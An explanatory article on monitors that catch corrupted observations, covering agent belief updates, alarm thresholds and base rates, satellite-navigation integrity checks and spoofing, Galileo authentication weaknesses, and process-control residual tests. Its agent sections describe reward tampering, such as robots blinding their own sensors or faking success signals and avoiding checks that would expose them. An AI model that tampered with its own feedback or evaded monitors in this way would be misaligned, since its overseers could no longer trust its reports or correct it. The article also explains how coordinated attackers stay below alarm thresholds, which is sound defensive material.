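# Detecting corrupted observations before an agent acts on them

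## What an agent can check its observations against

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. Examples include an aircraft's autopilot and a language model that runs commands on a computer. Neither has direct access to the world, so both act on observations, such as sensor readings, images, scores or the output of a software tool. Corruption is any process that makes an observation misreport the state of the world. A monitor, or detector, is a procedure that takes observations and decides whether to raise an alarm. Several fields have built monitors to catch wrong observations before someone or something acts on them and does harm. Control engineers call this fault detection, computer security specialists call it intrusion detection, and machine-learning researchers call it out-of-distribution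 detection, which means spotting inputs drawn from a different source than the data on which a model was trained.

### The observation loop

A robot vacuum cleaner might have a camera, wheel-speed sensors and a dirt sensor. The popular science website Explain that Stuff describes the dirt sensor in one well-known model as a piezoelectric crystal, which gives off a small electrical pulse whenever a particle strikes it. If there are many pulses, the robot goes back over the same patch. The state is the actual situation, here the positions of the robot and the dirt. The observation is the camera image, the wheel speed and the pulses. The action is a movement, which changes the state and therefore the next observation. The designers might also train the robot with a reward, a number that its software is designed to maximize and that rises with the dirt collected. The reward also comes from the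 sensors, because no instrument can measure the floor's cleanliness directly.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a security survey, uses the same loop to describe language-model agents, whose actions are calls to software tools. Because the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given everything observed and done so far. The agent updates this belief after each new observation using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each state by the likelihood, which is the chance of that observation if the state were the real one, and rescales the results to sum to one.

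Corruption misleads an agent by making its likelihoods wrong. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that a room is dirty. A working sensor stays silent over a patch of clean floor 90% of the time, and over a patch of dirty floor 20% of the time. One silent patch lowers the probability of dirt from 50% to 18%, and five lower it below 0.1%. If fluff covers the sensor's crystal, the sensor is silent everywhere. Silence then carries no information and the probability should stay at 50%, but the robot still applies the old likelihoods, so it grows more confident with each reading until it is almost certain that the room is clean.

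### Where corruption comes from

The fluff is a random fault. Sensors also drift, drop out or lose their calibration. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, identifies gradual faults as especially hard to detect because the readings stay plausible while their accuracy declines.

A working sensor can give a wrong reading in conditions its design did not allow for. Robot vacuums, for example, have infrared sensors underneath that keep the vacuums from falling down stairs. Roborock's *Why does robot cleanner refuse to clean the dark carpet?*, a manufacturer's help page, explains that dark carpet triggers these sensors just as a drop does. Another manufacturer's page, eufy's *Why Is RoboVac Not Suitable for Black Flooring or Carpet?*, reports the same problem for every robot vacuum on the market that relies on infrared.

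An outside attacker may spoof a sensor by feeding it a forged signal that passes as real, such as a false satellite signal broadcast to a navigation receiver. Language-model agents have many more inputs that an attacker could exploit. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists tool outputs, retrieved passages, web content, logs, sensors and messages from other agents among the inputs that agents fail to verify.

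An agent may also interfere with its own sensors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes. It could earn that reward by disabling its own vision.

Control engineers often use one word, "fault", for most of these causes. Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, define it broadly enough to cover both worn hardware and adversarial manipulation. But judging a monitor requires separating the causes. An adaptive adversary knows the monitor and shapes the corruption to stay under its alarm threshold, which a clogged crystal does not do. When an agent interferes with its own sensors, it is both the system best placed to check them and the one whose reward rises if the check misses the corruption.

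### Observations of success

An agent observes the world through data such as wheel speeds and images, but it may also receive feedback on how well it has done, such as a reward, a passed software test or a "task complete" message. This feedback can also be corrupted. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. In the paper's example, a simulated robot pushes diamonds into a goal area, and its reward counts the diamonds it can see there. Certain squares of the grid add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to the camera lens. The robot gets the highest observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

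An agent can earn undeserved reward even when its observations are accurate. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust in order to collect it again. The designers rewarded the wrong thing, but the dirt sensor accurately detects the incoming dirt, so a monitor that checks sensors would correctly find no fault.

Everitt and colleagues also note that an agent has some reason to leave a sensor alone if it needs that sensor to navigate, as a robot with only one camera does. If a separate sensor determines the reward, that reason disappears. This makes it harder for designers to check an agent's success independently, since a separate sensor would otherwise be the natural way to do so. Attackers also have reason to tamper with evidence of success. *Artificial Id* (2026), which studies agents that adapt to the consequences of their behaviour,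 argues that an attacker who alters apparent outcomes can steer such an agent without giving it a command.

### A monitor as a test between two hypotheses

A monitor has to decide whether an observation is clean or corrupted. Many monitors compute a residual, the difference between what the agent observed and what a model or another sensor predicts, and raise an alarm when the residual passes a threshold.

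Suppose the vacuum cleaner compares the speed measured at its wheels with the speed at which the floor moves past its camera. On good floor, the difference is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 centimetres per second. When the wheels slip, they turn faster than the robot moves, and the mean difference rises to 4 with the same standard deviation. An alarm threshold of 2 gives false alarms on 16% of clean readings and misses 16% of slipping ones. Raising the threshold to 4 cuts false alarms to 2.3% but increases misses to 50%. No threshold improves both rates, so the choice depends on how much harm each error does. Roborock does not let owners switch off the stair sensors, accepting that some carpet will go uncleaned in exchange for fewer falls.

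When a monitor raises no alarm, the result is also ambiguous. *Chapter 4. FDI Approach*, a text on fault detection and isolation, states that a residual below the threshold means either that the system works properly or that it has a fault the method cannot detect.

Researchers who want to compare monitors without fixing a threshold usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a random corrupted case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The slip monitor's AUROC is 0.92, but with the threshold high enough to hold false alarms to 1%, it catches only 37% of slipping readings.

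The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the residuals under corruption with the residuals without it. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, it is the square of the shift divided by twice the square of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 2, the slip of 4 gives 16 ÷ 8 = 2, and a slip of 0.4 gives 0.02. When the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical, and no test of those residuals can detect the corruption.

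The divergence also determines time to alert, the delay between harmful corruption and the alarm. Evidence from independent readings adds up, so a hundred readings of the weak slip provide as much as one of the strong slip. Suppose the designers tolerate one false alarm per 10,000 clean readings. In sequential detection theory, the shortest achievable average delay is then roughly the natural logarithm of 10,000, which is 9.2, divided by the divergence. That is about 5 readings for the strong slip and 460 for the weak one. Engineers can sometimes increase the divergence. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) describes adding a signal to the control commands to make the residuals before and after an attack differ as much as possible, within a limit on how much the signal degrades control.

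### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if corruption is rare. If 1 observation in 10,000 is corrupt, a monitor that catches 99% of corrupt observations and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones will raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one.

| Of 1,000,000 observations | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 100 | 99 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |

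Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would stop 9,999 times for good readings.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses these same rates for a medical test and then turns to a small computer network. The network produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which involve intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real, so the false alarm rate dominates the result. Axelsson takes studies of plant operators to suggest that most people would lose faith in the device well before half its alarms were false.

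The assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 suits random faults better than attacks. An attacker chooses when to forge the readings, so the long-run average is a poor guide to how likely a reading is to be corrupted during an attack.

Requiring two checks to agree greatly reduces false alarms if their errors are independent. Two monitors with the figures above would both raise an alarm on about 98 of the corrupted observations and about 100 of the clean ones, so about half of the joint alarms would be real. If the same glare causes both monitors to err, most of that gain is lost.

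### The other side of the comparison

An agent can check a reading only by comparing it with other information, and the check can be no more reliable than that information.

The most direct way to check a sensor's reading is to compare it with another sensor's. Redundancy means having more independent information about a quantity than is needed to estimate it, and hardware redundancy provides that information through extra instruments. The same approach works for software. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, recommends checking whether performance figures, request traces and logs agree within a tolerance set beforehand on clean data. But the number of instruments can overstate a design's redundancy. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that different sensors may share a clock, a power supply, a calibration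 procedure or training data, and a failure in one of these can corrupt all their readings at once.

An agent can also check a sensor against a model of the system's dynamics instead of a second instrument, which engineers call analytical redundancy. Sheikhi and colleagues give a minimal example, a system in which the output plus its rate of change always equals the input. If the output reads 2 and is rising at 1 per second, the input should be 3. If the controller actually sent 2.5, the difference, called the residual, is 0.5, and something is wrong. A useful residual stays near zero under ordinary disturbances and moves away from zero when a fault occurs. Both are harder to achieve with a poor model.

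Where no good model exists, a monitor can compare current observations with past data. It needs trusted data, examples known to be free of corruption, to define what is normal. Something new but harmless, such as dark carpet, can still resemble danger. Axelsson notes that an attacker may also cause the opposite error by gradually training a self-learning detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

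The last kind of comparison uses a secret the attacker lacks. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) explains how a defender can add small random variations, called a watermark, to the control input. The physics of the system carries these variations through to the sensors. An attacker who replays old recordings also replays the old variations, and the detector finds that they do not match. Cryptographic signatures apply the same principle to messages. For example, the authentication service described in the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) lets satellite receivers verify where navigation data came from. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a cryptographically committed log of an agent's behaviour is evidence that the record has not been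 altered, but not that it is true or complete. A signed log from the fluff-covered dirt sensor would accurately record that the sensor reported nothing. The same paper has to assume that the attacker does not control every relevant source at once, because someone who controls both sides of a comparison can make them agree.

An agent can also act to create something to check its observations against. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) uses a robot's control inputs to make faults easier to detect and tell apart. In the diamond example, a few steps would expose the taped pictures, because they would stay fixed in the robot's view while a real diamond would shift. However, a robot that benefits from the pictures might never take those steps.

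### From alarm to action

Detecting that something is wrong is easier than identifying which source is corrupted. When a robot's wheels and camera disagree about its speed, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third independent measurement can show which source is wrong if only one of the three has failed. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a design for automated vehicles, applies this idea by running several different perception models in parallel with a voting mechanism. If two of the models share a blind spot, the vote can reject the correct model's output.

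These checks take time, and both the alarm and the response to it must come before the harm. The European GNSS Agency's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2021) describes its satellite navigation service as intended for transport where lives could be at risk if accuracy degrades and users aren't warned within a specified "time to alert". Suppose the vacuum cleaner compares speeds ten times a second while moving at 30 centimetres per second. It needs about 5 readings to detect the strong slip, and travels 15 centimetres in that time. It needs 460 to detect the weak slip, and travels nearly 14 metres. That delay may be harmless in a corridor, but it is far too long near a staircase.

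Even a timely alarm is useless without a fallback, something else the agent can do or rely on once it rejects an observation. Stopping is often a poor fallback, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of a balancing robot, a platform carrying a person and a robot holding something hot. In tests of a driving monitor, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 30 failures in which the fallback started but was insufficient, and 9 in which detection was late or absent. Better detection alone would therefore have rescued few of the failed runs in that system. The fallback may also depend on whatever has just failed. According to *Physical AI* (2026), shared sensing or timing failures can invalidate both the fallback and the original safeguard. *Connected Dependability Cage* tries to avoid this with a separate perception path that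 uses geometry and no learned model.

An agent often has more time to check an observation of success. If a cleaning robot mistakenly observes that the floor is clean, the harm begins when it stops cleaning and reports a clean floor, and most owners could wait another minute for that report. But the robot usually lacks a second source to consult. Amodei and colleagues suggest occasional detailed human evaluations, which are accurate but take a lot of effort. The robot can use them to learn when to trust signals that are easier to obtain, such as visible dirt.

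## Design calculations and signal tests in satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from radio signals whose format is public. Aircraft rely on that position when pilots cannot see the runway, so aviation engineers wanted receivers to check it themselves, with a calculated limit on the error that the check could miss. They developed receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), in which the receiver checks its position using signals from more satellites than it needs to calculate the position. RAIM works well when a single satellite fails but protects much less against an attacker who forges many signals at once, so engineers have added tests of the signals themselves, comparisons with other sensors, and cryptography.

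### How a spare satellite reveals a fault

Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time at which the signal left. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to estimate its distance from the satellite. Engineers call this estimate a pseudorange because the receiver's inexpensive clock distorts it. Liu and Papadimitratos (2024), in *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information*, explain that the distortion can reach hundreds of metres after one second but is the same for every satellite. The receiver therefore has four unknowns: its three coordinates and one clock error.

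Four satellites give four equations, and some position will fit them exactly even if one satellite's measurement is wrong. A fifth satellite makes a check possible, because five equations in four unknowns have a common solution only if the measurements are consistent. The receiver needs six satellites to find and exclude the faulty one. It drops each satellite in turn and tests whether the other five measurements are consistent. With only five satellites, dropping one would leave four, which always fit some position exactly, so the test could not identify the faulty satellite.

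Noise keeps real measurements from agreeing perfectly. Residual-based RAIM finds the position that best fits all the pseudoranges, squares each residual, divides it by the expected noise variance and adds up the results. With normally distributed noise and no fault, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of satellites minus four. The receiver raises an alarm if the sum passes a threshold. A fault raises the expected sum by an amount called the noncentrality.

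A simpler case shows how much error can go undetected. Suppose five instruments measure the same altitude, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and one also has a bias b. The best estimate is the average, which the bias shifts by b/5. It changes the faulty reading's residual by 0.8b and each of the other residuals by −0.2b, so the noncentrality is (0.64 + 4 × 0.04)b²/σ², or 0.8b²/σ². Five readings of one unknown leave four degrees of freedom.

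If the designers accept one false alarm in 1,000 checks, the threshold is 18.5. If they also accept one missed detection in 1,000, the noncentrality has to reach about 51, which means a bias of about 8σ and a shift of 1.6σ in the average. A larger bias would be missed less often, so 1.6σ is the largest shift a single fault can cause with at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of going undetected. The average's ordinary noise, with a standard deviation of 0.45σ, adds to this shift.

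### From a test to a bound on the error

The alert limit is the largest position error that an aircraft can tolerate during a given operation. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds this limit without the crew receiving a warning within the time to alert. A receiver cannot measure its own error, so it calculates a protection level, which is a distance that the error should exceed with a probability no greater than the permitted integrity risk. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the crew cannot perform the operation, even if the calculated position is correct.

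LPV-200 is a demanding approach in which satellite signals guide the aircraft sideways and vertically until it is 200 feet above the ground. The usual design figures are a vertical alert limit of 35 metres, an integrity risk of 2 in 10 million per approach and a time to alert of about 6 seconds. False alarms are also limited, because each one interrupts the approach. Dunik and Orejas (2024), in *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, give the limit as 8 in a million per 15 seconds.

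They also set out solution separation, a form of RAIM that leads directly to a protection level:

1. The receiver calculates its position from all the satellites, then recalculates it leaving out each satellite in turn.
2. It raises an alarm if any of these partial solutions is further from the full solution than a threshold, which depends on the permitted false alarm rate.
3. For each partial solution, it adds the threshold to an allowance for that solution's own noise. The largest total is the protection level.

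If the third satellite is faulty, the solution that omits it contains only ordinary noise, so it should lie within the noise allowance of the true position. If there is no alarm, the full solution lies within the threshold of that partial solution, so the full solution's error should be at most the threshold plus the noise allowance. The receiver does not have to identify the faulty satellite, because it does the same calculation for every satellite.

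In the altitude example, leaving out one reading changes the average by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.22σ. Dividing a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 among the five comparisons gives a threshold of 0.83σ. The average of the remaining four readings has a standard deviation of 0.5σ, so an allowance of 1.55σ covers its error in all but 1 in 1,000 cases. Adding the threshold and the allowance gives a protection level of about 2.4σ, or 12 metres if σ is 5 metres.

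A missed detection rate of 1 in 1,000 applies only when there is a fault. If each of the five instruments has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty, the chance that one is faulty and causes an unflagged error beyond the protection level is about 5 in 100 million. Calculating such a low figure requires a fault rate that is small and known.

It also needs the right assumptions about noise. Dunik and Orejas examine a receiver that checks its position every second, although pseudorange errors typically persist for about 100 seconds, so successive checks are far from independent. Engineers commonly treat each 15 seconds as a single check and give it the whole vertical allowance of 4 false alarms in a million. Dunik and Orejas calculate that each one-second check should get only about 1.3 in a million, so the common method sets the rate about three times too high.

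### More satellites and more kinds of fault

The first RAIM receivers relied on the American Global Positioning System (GPS). Advanced RAIM combines several constellations, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo, which increases redundancy but adds a new kind of fault, in which an error by a constellation's operator could corrupt all of its satellites together. Workshop slides from the International Civil Aviation Organization, ICAO (2026), use a fault probability of 1 in 100,000 for each satellite and 1 in 10,000 for each constellation.

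These figures determine which combinations a receiver has to test. With 20 satellites in view there are 190 pairs. If faults are independent, the chance that both satellites in some pair are faulty is about 2 in 100 million. That is a tenth of the integrity risk permitted for an LPV-200 approach, so a designer might reasonably leave it unmonitored. A constellation fault is 500 times more likely than the permitted risk, so the receiver also has to calculate its position with each constellation left out in turn. Some designs, such as the one in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026), also test for two simultaneous faults, whether in two satellites, two constellations or one of each.

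The same ICAO slides project worldwide coverage of LPV-200 approaches with advanced RAIM. In March 2023, ICAO's council adopted standards for using four constellations on two frequencies, according to its *Update on Dual Frequency Multi-constellation (DFMC)*. Advanced RAIM is among the systems the standards cover.

The calculation does not cover some failures. The Philippine aviation authority, CAAP (2023), applies the requirements for satellite signals to a "fault-free" receiver, meaning one with no failures that affect integrity. A fault in the receiver's software could corrupt the position and the protection level at the same time.

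### Why coordinated spoofing defeats the calculation

RAIM's guarantee depends mainly on faults being few and independent, and a spoofer deliberately violates both conditions. The table uses the five earlier altitude readings to show what happens when an attacker adds the same bias to several of them. The last column gives the largest shift that would still escape detection once in 1,000 checks.

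| Biased readings | Shift in the average | Noncentrality | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2b | 0.8b²/σ² | 1.6σ |
| 2 | 0.4b | 1.2b²/σ² | 2.6σ |
| 3 | 0.6b | 1.2b²/σ² | 3.9σ |
| 4 | 0.8b | 0.8b²/σ² | 6.4σ |
| 5 | b | 0 | No limit |

When four of the five readings are biased, the test is as sensitive as when only one is, but the outlier is the unbiased reading. A system that excludes the outlier would discard its only good measurement. When all five are biased, the residuals are the same as with no attack.

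An attacker can calculate the pseudoranges that a satellite receiver would measure at some other place and forge signals to match. These pseudoranges agree with one another, so every partial solution gives the same false position, and the protection level may be only a few metres. This is a special case of the general limits on detecting coordinated sensor attacks.

Wesson, Gross and colleagues (2017), in *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring*, note that to evade simple RAIM, an attacker must forge more than N − 4 of the N signals a receiver is tracking. With nine satellites, that means at least six. The three remaining genuine signals are too few to determine the four unknowns, so they can be consistent with a false position. With more satellites, the attacker must forge more signals, but a transmitter that can imitate six satellites may also be able to imitate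 ten.

### Tests of power and signal shape

A receiver can sometimes detect forged signals before it calculates a position. It finds a satellite by sliding a copy of that satellite's code along the incoming radio signal until the two match, which produces a symmetrical peak in their correlation. A common kind of spoofer lines up its forgery with the real signal and then slowly pulls the receiver's tracking away from the real signal. While both signals are present, their peaks overlap and distort each other. The spoofer can avoid this distortion by transmitting so strongly that the real signal disappears into the noise, but then the total received power is unusually high.

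Wesson and colleagues' power-distortion detector measures both quantities. It sorts each observation into one of four categories: no interference, multipath (reflections, usually from buildings), spoofing, or jamming (interference that drowns out the real signals). The boundaries between categories depend on the penalty assigned to each mistake. Missing a spoofing attack generally carries a penalty of 1, and a false alarm carries 0.4. Mistaking spoofing for jamming carries only 0.2, because the receiver stops reporting a position whichever of the two it detects.

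The researchers tested the detector on 27 recordings, which gave more than 900,000 tests. Six recordings contained spoofing, four contained jamming, and the rest were clean or had heavy reflections. The detector raised no false alarms on the clean recordings and had a false alarm rate of 0.57% on those with heavy reflections. In five of the six spoofing recordings and all four jamming recordings, it classified every observation made during the attack as an attack. However, it labelled 82% of the spoofing observations as jamming.

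The sixth spoofing recording was harder to detect because the attacker controlled the forged signal precisely enough to cancel the real one at first, which would be difficult outside a laboratory. The detector classified 24% of observations during this attack as harmless, although it caught the attack on every channel soon after the forged signal began to pull away from the real one. The other five attacks were probably easier to detect than a real attack would be, because their recordings contained some extra electronic noise.

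At ten tests per second, the false alarm rate of 0.57% amounts to one false alarm about every 18 seconds on each channel, where a channel tracks one satellite. Wesson and colleagues calculate that requiring six channels to raise an alarm together would reduce this to one every 2.5 years, provided that reflections affect each channel independently. Near a large building, one surface might reflect several signals at once, which would make false alarms more frequent. The researchers removed short bursts of unintentional jamming from their city recordings, but a receiver in use would encounter such bursts and probably raise alarms.

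In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*, Kriezis, Chen and colleagues tested a related idea outdoors with receivers costing under $400. They recorded data in September 2024 at Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where organizers broadcast known interference. Spoofing also affects flights in service, mostly near conflict zones, but at Jammertest the researchers knew exactly when each attack began and ended.

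Their monitor raises an alarm when received power rises 1.92 decibels above normal. They chose this threshold using interference-free data from Stanford University, aiming for one false alarm every 12 days. In Norway, the receivers detected interference more than 99% of the time it was present. When no test was under way, the receivers raised alarms between 0.1% and 0.8% of the time, largely because they were slow to react when tests began or ended.

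Distinguishing spoofing from jamming was much harder. Each extra decibel of jamming power weakens a satellite signal relative to the noise by about one decibel, whereas a spoofed signal stays strong. The spoofing at this event consisted of rebroadcast satellite signals. The receivers labelled it correctly 53% to 67% of the time using signals from a satellite that stays fixed in the sky, but less than 3% of the time using GPS signals. GPS signals naturally vary in strength as the satellites move, so a spoofed signal has to be very strong to look abnormal.

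Part of this failure was harmless, because in two of the seven spoofing tests the receiver examined in detail never locked on to the forged signals. It could not label them as spoofing, but they did not control its position either. A warning of interference would still be enough for an aircraft to switch to another means of navigation. Knowing that the cause was spoofing would matter more to someone deciding whether to trust positions the receiver had already reported.

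### Comparisons with networks and motion sensors

Smartphones cannot run many of these signal tests. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026) point out in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* that ordinary phones do not give software access to the raw match between the signal and the code. But phones also have motion sensors and can estimate their position from Wi-Fi and mobile networks.

*GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) combines motion sensors with network positions. Motion sensors measure short movements well but accumulate error, while network positions are noisy but do not drift. The method fits a smooth path to both and raises an alarm when the satellite position departs from that path. On driving data with simulated networks, it detected 88% of spoofed positions at a false alarm rate of 5%.

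The researchers also tested four models of Android phone at the 2024 Jammertest, in a village with little network coverage, where network positions were sparse and inaccurate. A version of the method that used only network positions detected 36% to 54% of spoofed positions at false alarm rates of 5% to 15%. Adding the motion sensors improved detection by up to 32%. Even at the 5% false alarm rate, a phone that updates its position every second would raise about three false alarms a minute, which would be a nuisance in practice. Waiting for several alarms in a row might help, but the researchers did not test that.

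This method assumes that the networks and motion sensors have not been compromised. A 2024 extension of RAIM by the same researchers drops that assumption for networks. It calculates positions from many subsets of satellites, Wi-Fi access points and mobile base stations, smooths them using motion sensors, and combines the results into a map of how likely each position is. It raises an alarm if the satellite-derived position has a low likelihood on this map.

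Liu and Papadimitratos derive a condition for recovering the true position when forgeries are coordinated. Honest subsets must outnumber those that could support the false position. In their formula, a subset can support the false position if it contains at least one forgery and no more than three honest satellites. If a receiver tracks ten satellites and three are forged, there are 64 honest subsets and 22 that could support the false position. If four are forged, the two counts are reversed. The measurements would still disagree, so the receiver could raise an alarm, but a vote among subsets could choose the wrong position.

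Wi-Fi and mobile networks add more honest subsets unless the attacker forges those signals too. In an experiment, the method detected more than 90% of spoofed positions at a false alarm rate of 5%. The experiment used data recorded on a real walk of about 17 minutes, altered to simulate an attack with two spoofed satellite signals and three false Wi-Fi access points. Two spoofed satellite signals are a fairly easy case for RAIM, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform near the point where honest subsets lose their majority.

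Comparing subsets can also expose rogue Wi-Fi access points. In *Position-based Rogue Access Point Detection*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2024) calculated a device's indoor position from different groups of access points. Groups that included a rogue access point gave inconsistent positions. In simulated attacks on data from a shopping mall, the method detected between 65% and 97% of rogue signals at false alarm rates of 1% to 10%. A phone could run this test before using Wi-Fi to check its satellite position.

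### Authenticated messages and replayed signals

Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, delays the release of keys so that receivers can verify the source of navigation data. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a tag calculated from the data and a secret key, and publishes the key later. A receiver that had the data and tag before the key became public can use the key to check that they came from Galileo. Each key can be used to calculate the one published before it, so the receiver can also verify the key itself.

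Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make a valid tag, so receivers must reject late messages. They compare their own clock with the time given in the signal and typically allow a difference of up to 30 seconds.

*From Testing to Operations*, an announcement by the European Union's space agency (EUSPA), dates the first public test broadcasts of OSNMA to November 2021. The service became operational on 24 July 2025. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all newly registered trucks and buses in the European Union have needed a tachograph with OSNMA since December 2025. OSNMA helps receivers identify navigation data that Galileo did not authenticate, but the centre states that the service does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming.

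The tag leaves a large gap in protection because it does not authenticate signal arrival times, which a receiver uses to calculate its position. An attacker can rebroadcast genuine signals with a short delay, leaving the messages and tags intact. A delay of one millionth of a second changes a pseudorange by 300 metres, while the time check allows 30 seconds.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, found a further weakness in the time check, which compares the receiver's clock with the signal but does not establish that either shows the true time. If an attacker can also change the receiver's clock, old signals appear current, and so do forged messages with tags made from published keys. In tests, two commercial receivers and two software-based ones all accepted the false signals as authentic and reported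 positions and times that the attackers had chosen. The attacks did not break the cryptography, and a receiver with a secure and accurate clock would have rejected the outdated messages.

Galileo's operators are working on a second service that authenticates the ranging signal, which receivers use to measure distance. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* reports that internal testing began in December 2025 and that encryption is planned for almost the whole constellation in 2026. Encryption should make these signals much harder to forge, but attackers will still be able to rebroadcast them without decoding them, so receivers will still need a reliable clock and checks on signal power, signal shape and movement.

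## Fault and attack detection in process control

A waterworks or chemical plant often has only one instrument for each quantity, so engineers build monitors that compare each reading with a model's prediction based on earlier readings and the controller's commands. These monitors detect many faults within minutes, but they do poorly on faults whose effects the plant's controllers cancel out. They also cannot detect an attacker who keeps the difference between each reading and its prediction below the alarm threshold, though they can limit how quickly that attacker does damage.

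### Predicting the next reading

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, use the standard model of a plant that a computer samples at regular intervals:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C·x(k) + v(k)

Here x is the plant's state at step k, u contains the commands, y contains the sensor readings, and w and v are random noise in the process and the sensors, respectively. The matrices A, B and C describe how the state evolves, how commands affect it and how sensors measure it.

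A Kalman filter estimates the state by predicting each reading and then correcting itself according to the prediction error z:

x̂(k+1) = A·x̂(k) + B·u(k) + K·z(k), where z(k) = y(k) − C·x̂(k)

The prediction error is called the residual. The gain K sets how far the filter moves its estimate towards each new reading. If the model is right and there is no fault or attack, the residuals are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a covariance Σ that engineers can calculate in advance.

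Suppose a tank has one level sensor. The level changes unpredictably between readings, with a variance of 1 mm², and the sensor's noise has a variance of 2 mm². The filter's equations then give a gain of 0.5 and a prediction error with a variance of 4 mm², or a standard deviation of 2 mm.

### Large errors and small lasting ones

As in a satellite receiver, a chi-squared test scales the errors by their normal size, using the formula zᵀΣ⁻¹z. With one sensor, this is z²/4. A threshold of 10.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000 readings, so only an error above 6.6 mm raises an alarm.

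If the tank starts to leak and its level drops 2 mm between readings, the error settles at an average of −4 mm rather than growing without limit, because the filter keeps correcting itself. The chi-squared test flags only about one in ten of these readings.

The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up small errors instead. In the form that Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, use, the sum starts at zero and follows this rule:

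S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |z(k)| − δ)

The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold τ, then resets S to zero. The allowance δ has to exceed the normal average of |z|, which is 1.6 mm for the tank, so that S keeps falling back to zero in normal operation. With δ = 2.5 and τ = 8, the tank's CUSUM gives fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 readings. The table shows one possible run after the leak begins.

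| Reading | Size of error (mm) | Chi-squared value (alarm above 10.8) | CUSUM (alarm above 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at the sixth reading, while no single error reaches the chi-squared threshold. But CUSUM can miss a leak of 1 mm per reading, because the average error size is then 2.3 mm, which is less than δ, so the sum does not build up steadily. A smaller δ would catch this leak, but the designers would then have to raise τ to keep false alarms down, which would delay other alarms.

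Urbina and colleagues saw the same difference on SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a room-sized water plant in Singapore built for research. They kept an acid pump running while its reported status was off. With both tests set to a false alarm probability of 1%, only CUSUM detected the attack.

### Monitoring without equations

Engineers often lack good equations for a plant with dozens of sensors. They can instead record normal operation and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which readings usually vary together. The monitor keeps the few directions, or components, that account for most of the variation and computes two statistics:

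- T² = Σ tᵢ²/λᵢ, where tᵢ is the observation's position along component i and λᵢ is the normal variance along it. T² is large when readings move together as usual but unusually far.
- The squared prediction error, SPE = ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the closest match to the readings x that the components can produce. SPE is large when readings break their usual relationship.

For example, two flow meters on one pipe might have readings that are scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.98. If both read 2, T² is about 4 and SPE is zero. If one reads 1 and the other −1, T² is zero, but SPE is 2, which is 100 times its normal average. Neither reading is far from normal, so separate limits on each meter would miss the disagreement.

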